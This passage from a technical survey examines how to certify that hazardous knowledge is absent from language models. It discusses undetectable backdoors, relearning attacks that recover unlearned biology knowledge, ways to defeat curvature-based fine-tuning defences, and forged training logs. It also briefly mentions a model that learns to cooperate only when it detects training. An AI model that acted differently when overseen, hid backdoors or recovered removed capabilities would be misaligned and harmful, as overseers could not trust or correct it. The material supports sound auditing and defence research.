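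If the changed program gave the right answer at x*, it would behave exactly like the original, so the defender couldn't efficiently tell the two obfuscated versions apart. The restricted key reveals nothing about the right answer at x*, so swapping in the wrong answer also makes no difference that the defender can efficiently detect. The defender therefore does almost no better than random guessing, despite having the code and the trigger. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model fails to distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones.

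### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In some cases a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by replacing the suspicious model with a "canonical" one. The defender first chooses a distribution of clean models that does not depend on the suspicious one, such as the models that honest training would produce. Whatever backdoor the supplier planted, the replacement must have almost the same distribution as these clean models, or give almost the same answers. This resembles indistinguishability from a retrained model, except that the supplier may be dishonest. The supplied model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can test.

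One of their methods works when the right answers are close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the answer for an input x, the defender queries the model at two other points on a line with x and extrapolates. For example, if the model outputs 7 at 3 and 11 at 5, the straight line through these points gives 19 at 9, whatever the model outputs at 9. The defender chooses the points so that each is individually uniformly random, so they rarely hit inputs where the attacker altered the model's output. Taking the median of many attempts removes the remaining outliers.

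The method needs no correctly labelled data. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, but the errors do. With 1,000 dimensions, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee answers accurate to within 1.

A second method produces an entire clean model when a few strong patterns determine the answers. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the right answer depends on whether three particular bits contain an even or odd number of ones. There are 161,700 possible sets of three. The defender can identify the correct set from a supplied model that is right 90% of the time, wherever the attacker placed the errors. The defender then discards the supplied model and uses fresh data to estimate how strongly the pattern predicts the answer.

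These methods would remove an isolated fact stored behind a secret trigger, because the model's other answers don't imply it. They would also remove harmless isolated facts for the same reason, and a language model has to store a great many of those. Target knowledge that belongs to the general pattern would survive, since an honestly trained model would have it too. The proofs cover answers close to linear functions, polynomials or a few strong patterns of this kind, and nobody has shown that the right continuations of text have such a structure.

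Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose a different defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. It works only if the alterations are larger than the changes that activate the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a given one.

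### Honest, careless and dishonest developers

All the impossibility proofs use artificial constructions. Barak and colleagues describe their own counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce theirs. How much this matters depends on the developer.

An honest developer has no key to hide, and the theorems give no reason to think that gradient descent would produce a signature scheme. But some networks contain knowledge that no efficient query can obtain, so the developer can't prove that knowledge is absent from the weights just by showing that no efficient query obtains it. A valid proof has to use something specific to the model, such as how it was trained.

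An honest developer can provide that information. Christiano and colleagues note that anyone with the original, unrestricted key could easily detect their backdoor. They suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly help with real models. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in the informal sense that people can't understand its weights.

Their main concern is a model that learns, without anyone intending it, to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. The trigger in that case is not drawn at random, so their positive results may not apply. A defence that learns a new function from examples might also relearn the behaviour.

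Weights can also reveal more than queries without any dishonesty, as Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning attack showed.

A careless developer may train a model on documents that an outsider wrote to link a rare phrase to hazardous text. The outsider controls neither the weights nor the random numbers, so the undetectability theorems don't apply. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think existing statistical defences would probably detect backdoors planted through the data. Ordinary queries could still miss one, because even a five-word phrase from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10^20 possibilities. A developer who starts from somebody else's weights has a harder problem, because the supplier could have planted any backdoor the theorems allow.

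The theorems describe the case of a dishonest developer. Even if an auditor finds nothing by querying the model or testing its weights, the model may still contain a complete encrypted copy of the target knowledge. Proof that the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data wouldn't rule out the random-feature backdoor, which changes only the random numbers the algorithm uses.

The client could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together so that one honest participant is enough. This works if the client has already fixed the training algorithm and is paying only for computation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider it much harder to protect a client who also relies on the developer's expertise, and leave that problem open.

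## Extractors that may retrain the model

Someone who has a model's weights can train it further, which is often easier than finding a secret prompt or reading the activations. With enough text and computation, anyone can teach the target knowledge to any capable model, so absence cannot mean that retraining never produces the knowledge. To claim that knowledge is absent, one therefore has to limit the text and computation used for retraining, and compare the result with that of the same training on a model that never had the knowledge.

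### Absence up to a budget

Let a budget b limit both the training data and the computation. Let S_b(M) be the highest success that any training procedure in the extractor class can reach within b when it starts from M, and define S_b(R) in the same way for a reference model R. M lacks the target *up to budget B* if

> S_b(M) ≤ S_b(R) + ε for every b ≤ B

This is the simulation definition for a single target, with the simulator limited to the extractor's budget. The condition must also hold at every smaller budget. If M reaches 90% after an hour of training and R takes a year, a comparison at one year alone would show no difference.

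The reference model is necessary because a model that scores high after fine-tuning may have held the knowledge all along, learned it from the new text, or learned how to take the test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A model can pick up that habit in fine-tuning without learning any biology. The reference model can pick it up too, so comparing the two scores helps account for it.

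Suppose a developer compares two unlearned models with a model retrained without the hazardous documents. The table shows the best accuracy that attackers reached on four-option questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning text:

| Fine-tuning text | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 100,000 tokens | 27% | 55% | 27% |
| 1 million tokens | 30% | 62% | 31% |
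| 10 million tokens | 36% | 64% | 38% |
| 100 million tokens | 48% | 66% | 60% |

With a tolerance of three points, Model A's curve supports a claim of absence only for people who do no training. After 100,000 tokens, the model's accuracy is 28 points above the reference. Model B's curve supports the claim up to 10 million tokens. Its accuracy rises by 12 points over that range, which would suggest hidden knowledge if the reference had not also risen by 10. At 100 million tokens the gap is 12 points and the claim fails.

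Both curves show only the best attack anyone tried, so each is a lower bound on the true S_b. An auditor who tunes the attack carefully for M and carelessly for R will exaggerate the gap, and one who does the opposite will hide it.

### Facts that the attacker did not supply

If an attacker trains a model on a list of answers and then tests it on the same answers, a high score shows only that the model can memorise. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their 2024 attack by fine-tuning on one set of facts, T, and testing on an independent set, V. Training on T can undo whatever makes the model withhold facts of this kind, and because V is independent of T, the model cannot learn the facts in V from that training.

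They checked this with randomly generated names and birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these and trained it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, and its accuracy curve, which serves as a reference, is almost flat. No training procedure can beat guessing here, because the years in T carry no information about those in V. The six points above guessing may come from reporting the best of many settings on a few hundred questions.

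The headline figure of 88% is a ratio to the original model's accuracy after the same training, so a model that only guesses still scores above zero. If the original scores 75%, a model that knows nothing about V and gets 25% by guessing has a ratio of about 33%.

When the researchers had taught the model the birth years by fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods left a ratio below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. Retraining recovered much more of the knowledge that came from pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Tests that plant invented facts by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well a method removes real ones.

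They also tested whether the attack finds knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, which cut accuracy to 35%. Training on other birth years raised it to 83%. However, they expect the attack could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the network, because revealing some would not reveal the rest.

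### Matching outputs is not enough

A skill has no independent pieces to hold out, so testing for its absence relies entirely on the reference curve. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. Their reference model, the "oracle", has the same design but was trained only on the English.

The researchers then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the two models gave nearly the same outputs on this text (a divergence close to zero). But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned the language much faster. They tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) and used each model's best result. The result was the same when the target was multiplication and division and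 the model was allowed to keep addition and subtraction.

A guarantee about outputs, such as near access-freeness, therefore doesn't limit someone who can fine-tune the weights, even when the outputs match almost perfectly.

The researchers also trained a new, randomly initialised model to match the oracle's outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This suggested suppressing the target with ordinary unlearning and then *distilling* the result, which means training a fresh network to imitate its outputs. With three different unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. Results were weaker where the initial unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, RMU had left 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best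 method.

The data-processing inequality explains part of this. A student trained from scratch learns about the target only from its training text and the teacher's outputs on that text. If neither carries information about the target, the student's weights can't either. But Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled pretraining text that still contained the forget material, so the inequality guarantees nothing in their experiments, and the evidence comes from the relearning curves.

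Distilling into a fresh network costs a large share of the original training. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. It replaces the weights θ with

> (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α sets the amount of damage. With α near 0, the old weights survive and relearning is fast. As α grows, relearning slows and the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO relearned about as slowly as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

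On Google's Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in all the configurations tested. General accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute this to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus. There was no oracle for Gemma, so the relearning curves show an improvement over other methods but not how much knowledge remains compared with a model that never had it.

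### What filtered pretraining withstood

O'Brien and colleagues built such models at a larger scale, training 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main corpus. Accuracy on unrelated subjects did not noticeably change.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. They report that the models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected after training. The experiment measures how much training it takes to teach the subjects, since the fine-tuning text covered the tested material.

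Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for hidden knowledge by fine-tuning the models on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology, which could hardly teach the target knowledge. This quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning didn't improve the filtered models.

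The fine-tuning budget is small in absolute terms. All four runs together took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The guarantee also doesn't cover material the attacker puts in the prompt, and none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant passages in the prompt.

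Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, later fine-tuned the strictly filtered model and several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They counted the steps until accuracy on the biology questions passed 60%:

| Model | Accuracy before | Lowest learning rate tried | Highest learning rate tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unaltered | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 steps |
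| Llama with RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 steps |
| Llama with TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 steps |
| 6.9-billion-parameter model, strict filter | 40.8% | 47.6% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

An auditor who used only the lowest rate would conclude that TAR withstands 510 steps. The extractor class therefore has to include a range of learning rates, and the budget has to count the search over them. The filtered model resisted retraining longest at the highest rate, but for far fewer than 10,000 steps. The two studies scored the models differently. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that models could guess from the answer options alone, and also scored answers without showing the options. The comparison with Llama also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the filtered model is a different and generally weaker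 one. The right comparison would be with the same model trained without filtering.

More recent work on filtering is consistent with this. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and larger models needed more computation. Glarou and Jaggi suppress a subject during pretraining instead of removing the text. They tune the attacker's learning rate and measure how much fine-tuning the model needs to match an unfiltered one. This is a useful measure of the attacker's effort, but comparing the model with a filtered one would better show whether any knowledge remains.

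### Whether anyone has proved a minimum cost

These results are all measurements, so a better attack could overturn them. A proof would have to show that no procedure in a stated class recovers the target within the budget. When the procedure involves training the model, such a proof depends heavily on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss is

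> ½(10,000x² + y²)

Gradient descent with a fixed step size η multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η at each step. If η is above 0.0002, x grows without limit. So y can shrink by at most 0.02% per step, and takes more than 11,500 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

An attacker can escape it by changing the units. If u = 100x, the loss becomes ½(u² + y²), and a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum. Newton's method, which divides each gradient by the curvature, also takes one step, without changing the units.

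Rosati and colleagues study a defence of this type for neural networks. Their method, SpecDef, splits a layer into two factors of very different sizes. For example, a weight of 3 becomes 30,000 × 0.0001. The model's answers don't change because the product is the same, but adding just 0.0001 to the second factor now doubles the output. Ordinary training steps are much larger than the model can tolerate, so they destroy it.

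They prove that large factors force a high curvature somewhere in the loss, provided that the matrices on either side are suitably aligned. They connect curvature to training time through standard results. For a convex loss whose curvature is at most L, Nesterov's method, an accelerated form of gradient descent, gets within ε of the minimum after about

> √(2Ld²/ε)

steps, where d is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. This is the number of steps that is always enough. No method that uses only gradients has a better rate across all losses of this kind, but on a particular loss it may finish much sooner. With the loss ½Lx² alone, one step of size 1/L is enough however large L is. A higher L therefore takes away the attacker's guarantee of fast success without proving that the attacker will be slow.

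In tests, SpecDef stopped ordinary fine-tuning. With factors multiplied by 10,000, an unlearned Llama broke down at all five learning rates before it relearned the biology. Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, three optimizers that adapt to curvature, also failed once the multiplier was high enough. But small multipliers sometimes made relearning faster, and the method also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an attacker can undo this defense. Anyone who finds the two factors can multiply them back together. If the developer disguises the factors, the attacker can still spread each large one over k layers, which reduces it to its k-th root in each layer. A factor of one billion becomes about 178 in each of four layers. In an experiment with one protected layer and that multiplier, adding three layers let the model exceed 60% after 30 steps. When the researchers protected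 every layer of a 360-million-parameter model, the attacker needed a model four to ten times as large, depending on the multiplier. The number of layers the attacker must add grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

The paper also proves that, if the data are bounded and the activation functions are well behaved, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. The attack therefore applies to all such defences, but not to a model that lacks the knowledge, because making training efficient again doesn't supply missing facts.

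*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how much unlearning delays relearning by gradient descent. The proof assumes a strongly convex, smooth loss, which a language model doesn't have. The lower bound is zero, so the result doesn't guarantee the developer any delay.

### A radius around the weights

Some defences aim to withstand any weight change up to a given size, rather than a given number of retraining steps. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, define the *relearn margin* as the smallest change to the weights that brings the unwanted behaviour back. They train the model against the worst change within a radius ρ, but the training only approximates that change, so it does not certify any radius as safe.

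If somebody did certify a radius ρ, an attacker whose steps each move the weights by at most s would need at least ρ/s steps. With ρ = 1 and s = 0.01, that is 100 steps. Steps ten times as long reduce this minimum to ten, so the certificate has to state the step length as well as the radius.

A radius also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the developer uses. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can change a model's behaviour by an arbitrarily large amount, and gives the example of 30,000 × 0.0001. A developer can also make a large change to the weights have only a small effect. If the network rescales a layer's output to a fixed size, multiplying that layer's weight matrix by ten doesn't change the model's answers. But an attacker must then change the matrix ten times as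 much for the same effect, so its radius grows tenfold even though the model has lost no knowledge.

Experiments with this approach have had mixed results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tested sharpness-aware training, which also prepares a model for small changes to its weights, and found that it helped only inconsistently. Directing unlearning at the minor components of the model's activations more reliably lowered accuracy after relearning, in tests on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and the dates of historical events. The paper does not prove either result.

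### Proofs that hold for every optimizer

Certified removal covers fine-tuning, because its bound applies to any procedure that starts from the weights, whatever the optimizer, step size or training budget. But, as described earlier, nobody has a useful certificate of this kind for a large language model altered after training.

A second proof sets a minimum on the information an attacker must supply. Suppose the weights are independent of 1,000 random facts, each with four equally likely answers. To train the model to answer all of them reliably, an attacker must supply 2,000 bits of information about the answers, whatever optimizer they use. That is only 250 bytes, but the attacker must already have the answers. This is why the birth-year curve stays flat however long the training lasts.

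The bound can fall to zero for a hazardous procedure that follows from general science the model retains. An attacker could train the model to reason better on harmless problems, using data that contains none of the target knowledge, and then have it work out the procedure. A filtered reference model might improve just as much, so the knowledge would still count as absent under the definition.

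## What an auditor could check

Each of these definitions covers every extractor in a set, but an auditor can run only some of those extractors. For linear predictors, the auditor can cover the rest with a proof based on the class means. For most other sets, the auditor has to rely on failed attacks, a comparison with a reference model, or records of how the developer trained the model.

### What failed attacks show

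If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 3,000 failures an auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%.

This limit applies only to attempts drawn from the same distribution as the 3,000, and it may be too weak even for those. At 0.1% per attempt, someone who tries 1,000 times and can recognise a correct answer has a 63% chance of getting one. An auditor would need about 58,000 attempts, all failed, to show that this chance is at most 5%.

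Similar attempts provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions, and all rewordings of a question succeed or fail together, the auditor has only 100 independent attempts and the limit rises to 3%. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) report that in 45 trials, their rule for choosing among unlearned models never picked one produced by a method that merely suppresses answers. If the trials are independent, the rule would pick such a model at most 6.4% of the time. But the trials used only nine model architectures, and counting each architecture once raises the limit to 28.3%.

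Four-option multiple-choice tests need larger samples because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. If the model under test and the reference model both score 25%, the auditor needs about 10,000 questions for each model to rule out an advantage of one percentage point.

An adaptive extractor reads each answer before writing the next prompt. Its prompts don't come from the auditor's distribution, so the 0.1% limit doesn't apply to it. The auditor could count a whole adaptive attack as one attempt and repeat it 3,000 times, but the resulting limit would apply only to that attack, not to an improved version. Tu and colleagues define the quality of an unlearning method by the highest advantage that any efficient adversary can reach, but a practical test can measure only the best attack tried.

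### An audit with a known answer

Yang and Yeung evaluated the tests on models whose knowledge they controlled. They used nine open models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, from five families, with five random seeds each, for a total of 45 model-seed pairs. For each pair, they trained the model on four invented facts to be forgotten later and four to be kept. They then built a reference model by repeating the training without the four to be forgotten. Without the facts to be kept, an unlearning method could succeed by restoring the model from before the training.

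The researchers produced 820 unlearned models with several methods and first examined a common criterion, which compares a model's outputs with the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Models that met this criterion still retained the facts. On new phrasings, their average loss on the answers they were meant to forget was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which makes those answers about 17 times as likely.

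Their own screening test uses new phrasings throughout. It measures how much the model's loss on each forgotten fact has changed since before the model learned any of the facts, and does the same for invented facts that no model has seen. The test rejects the unlearned model if the changes for the forgotten facts rank significantly lower than those for the invented facts.

The number of unseen facts determines whether the test can reject any model. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight rank lowest, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. Rejecting a model requires a p-value of 1/400 or less after correcting for testing 20 models at once, so the test would have passed every model, however much it retained. With 16 unseen facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models.

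Passing is weak evidence of forgetting. Only 28% of the 322 models that passed were statistically equivalent, within 0.93 nats, to a model that had never learned the facts.

Yang and Yeung also tried a fixed certificate with two further conditions. The loss on the facts to keep had to be at most 0.5 nats, and after the model relearned the forgotten facts, its outputs on other text had to return to within 0.5 nats of its outputs before unlearning. The reference model met all the conditions in only 1 of 45 cells. The thresholds were too strict, since even the model before unlearning failed the loss condition in 41 cells and the output condition in 31. An auditor without a reference model might have blamed the unlearning methods.

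The researchers then gave the screening test models whose knowledge they knew, using phrasings they had kept sealed until then:

| Model | Has the facts? | Cells in which the screening test accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | Yes | 0 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | No | 44 of 45 |
| Router | Yes | 10 of 45 |
| Output suppression | Yes | 28 of 45 |

The router sends any prompt that names a forgotten subject to the base model, and all other prompts to the model that knows the facts. The test usually detected the router because the two models treat unfamiliar facts slightly differently. A router that also sent every unfamiliar name to the base model would avoid this mismatch.

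Output suppression subtracts 10 from the score of each token in an answer the model is meant to forget, which divides that token's odds by about 22,000. The knowledge stays in the weights, and adding 10 back restores the answers. In 12 of 45 cells, the suppressed model passed the screening test and every other test that used only outputs. Yang and Yeung say detecting the suppression requires a relearning test or access to the weights.

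A later version of the test replaced the fixed thresholds with ones based on the reference model and on how much independent retraining runs differ. Of the 820 unlearned models, 38 passed, in 15 cells. But 29 of these came from the Qwen family, where retraining runs differed most and so the tolerance was widest, at 2.92 nats. With the narrowest tolerance, 0.82 nats, only four models passed. An auditor who bases the tolerance on retraining noise therefore makes the test easiest to pass where the reference model is least reliable.

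### Testing without a reference model

Output suppression is one example of a general limit that Yang and Yeung call the finite-query argument. For any fixed list of prompts an auditor sends, some possible model gives the same answers as the reference model on that list but uses knowledge of the target to answer every other prompt. The auditor can't tell the two models apart. Choosing each prompt in response to earlier answers doesn't help if the choice follows a fixed rule, because the model can match the reference on every prompt the rule selects.

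Prompts drawn at random after the developer has fixed the model are harder to evade. They limit how often the model can differ from the reference on the auditor's distribution, but they can miss rare prompts, including those that trigger a hidden backdoor. Yang and Yeung restrict their argument to auditors who only query the model and have no reference. They leave open what an auditor could certify with access to the weights, knowledge of the training process, or adaptive or random queries.

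They also state when an auditor can choose a good unlearned model without a reference. The auditor needs to know τ, the loss a retrained model would have on the forgotten facts. Under the paper's assumptions, a reliable rule for choosing exists if and only if the auditor can work out τ from the observable evidence, which consists of the candidates' losses on the forgotten facts, the losses on facts never learned, and the results of relearning.

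This is necessary because any fixed rule picks the same model in two situations with identical observations, even if their values of τ differ. The paper assumes that no model is adequate in both situations, so the rule must fail in one of them. This assumption is strong, since a model might be close enough to both targets.

For invented facts, an auditor can find τ by using facts of the same kind that the model never learned. This fails when the retained data imply the forgotten facts. On TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, the official retrained model has a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, because it can partly infer them from their style. The loss on new questions is about 8 nats, so the screening test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

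An auditor can estimate which case applies by putting the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and checking how well the model predicts the fact. In a controlled experiment, an estimate based on this check had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap between the retrained model and the model that had learned the facts. Hazardous procedures that follow from general chemistry resemble the TOFU case, so an auditor would need a reference model to test for them.

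### One set of weights, several histories

A developer could instead try to prove that it deleted certain data by showing the auditor the final weights or a log of the training run. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows why neither is enough. Most training uses *minibatches*, small groups of examples whose average gradient determines each change to the weights. Two different minibatches can have the same average gradient, so training with the data and training without it can produce the same weights at every step.

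Suppose a model has one weight w, and the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². A minibatch of 10, 20 and 60 and a minibatch of 25, 30 and 35 both average 30, so they produce exactly the same training step. A developer who trained on the 60 can replace the first minibatch with the second in the log, without changing the weights, and claim never to have used the 60. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*.

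They prove that forging becomes possible for any positive error tolerance if the developer can choose the minibatch size and keep drawing new data. The proof uses the fact that averages of large samples vary little. Let σ² be the total variance of the updates from single examples. By Chebyshev's inequality, the update from a minibatch of size b is more than ε away from its mean with probability at most

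> σ²/(bε²)

Two minibatches that both fall within ε of the mean are within 2ε of each other, so the developer can swap them. However, the theorem requires impractically large minibatches. If σ = 0.01 and ε = 10^−6, the bound guarantees nothing until a minibatch has more than 100 million examples.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues searched through random minibatches for the closest replacement. With 1,000 examples per minibatch, the error was around 10^−6.

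"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that a developer can define and prove unlearning only by reference to the algorithm it ran. This is right for claims about how a model was trained, but a claim about knowledge concerns what someone can extract from the weights, and identical weights allow the same extraction however they were produced. The forged log doesn't show that the knowledge is absent. The developer chose 25, 30 and 35 because they reproduce the effect of the 60, so the weights still depend on the 60. The weights would not depend on it if the developer had drawn new minibatches at random from the remaining data.

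Thudi and colleagues accept that certified removal gives a rigorous guarantee, but point out that someone must still check that the developer ran the certified algorithm.

### Can a verifier detect a forged log?

An auditor can repeat each logged training step and compare the result with the next saved set of weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how far honest repetitions differ because of rounding, and compared those differences with the errors that known forging methods produce. When a forger had to replace a whole minibatch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error at two common levels of numerical precision, and at least 100 times at a third.

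Replacing one example in a minibatch of 100 was harder to detect. At the third level of precision, bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than rounding error, but it varied during training. A forger has to replace the example every time it appears, so a noticeable error at one step may reveal that the log is forged.

The verifier also has to set an error threshold that allows for differences in hardware. On one small network, repeating a step on the same graphics card gave errors of about 10^−8, while moving to another card could give errors of 10^−6. A verifier who set the threshold at 10^−8 would reject an honest developer who used different hardware. The largest model in these experiments had 5.7 million parameters, so the figures may not carry over to large language models.

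*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves, under a condition on the data, that a randomly drawn example is very unlikely to work as a forgery. The result does not cover data engineered to make forgery possible, which a dishonest developer might use. Duplicates also make forging easy, since two copies of a document have the same gradient.

### What a proof of training certifies

A cryptographic proof can replace the log. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the dataset or the weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the committed model came from the committed data through a stated algorithm. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version for fine-tuning in which the proof fails if the developer swaps in a sample the data policy forbids, skips an update or changes a training setting.

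According to *ZKBoost* (2026), a sound proof of training establishes that the prover knows a dataset from which the algorithm produces the model. Another dataset could still produce the same model. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn that verified computation alone doesn't prevent forging, because a developer who chooses the minibatches can choose convenient ones. They add a verifiable random function, which selects the minibatches randomly and lets others check the selection. Near-duplicates in the retained data remain a problem, since even an honest random selection may include them. The system can flag them, but someone must then decide what to do with them.

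Proofs take little computation to check but a lot to make. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites about 15 minutes of proving per training step for VGG-11, an older image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports two to four minutes to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Proving that step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

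Methods that use less computation require more trust. A secure processor can attest to what it ran, but the auditor must trust its manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the computation and settle disagreements, which works if at least one is honest. Replaying saved checkpoints gives only statistical evidence.

Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the model's loss on text the auditor chooses, rather than prove how the model was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't tailor the model to the text after seeing it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this method to test a secret model on hazardous questions, but a model that suppresses its answers could still pass. Also, the proof applies to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers,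 which may behave differently from the version users run.

Even a complete and affordable proof of training would leave several things unproved about knowledge:

- It doesn't show that the dataset lacks the target. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights and auditors later ask for computations on them. An auditor could ask whether any document contains a listed term, but a paraphrase would escape the search.
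- It doesn't show that the target can't be deduced from the permitted documents.
- A proof of fine-tuning says nothing about what the starting weights already contained.

A proof of training is most useful alongside a theorem about the algorithm. If the developer proves that it ran differentially private training, the theorem's limit on each document's influence applies to the actual model. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves this, but only for models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

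### What each claim requires

An auditor needs different material for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Labels or answers | Weights | Reference model | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable information, or guardedness, at one layer | A concept label for each input | Yes, or the activations | No | No |
| Zero information about a fact | The answer used in each training run | Yes, from many runs | No | Yes, to confirm that only the fact varied |
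| Certified removal or differential privacy | No | No | No, because the proof compares algorithms | Yes, to show that the stated algorithm ran |
| Near access-freeness | No | No, if output probabilities are available | A safe model for each work | Yes, to show what each safe model trained on |
| No gain over a reference model on a target | Answers, or experts to judge them | Only if the extractor has them | Yes | Yes, for the reference model |
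| Absence up to a retraining budget | Answers that the fine-tuning text doesn't contain | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reference model |

Having the right material doesn't guarantee a proof, because probes and relearning attacks give only lower bounds on what an extractor could get.

An auditor who writes down every step of a weapons procedure to test whether a model knows it has created another copy to protect. The WMDP questions avoid this by testing only related knowledge.

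Much of the work on deletion responds to privacy law. Tu and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Yang and Yeung state that they do not claim their certificate satisfies a right to erasure. Such a right concerns data about a person, so it doesn't settle what it means for a model to lack a hazardous capability.
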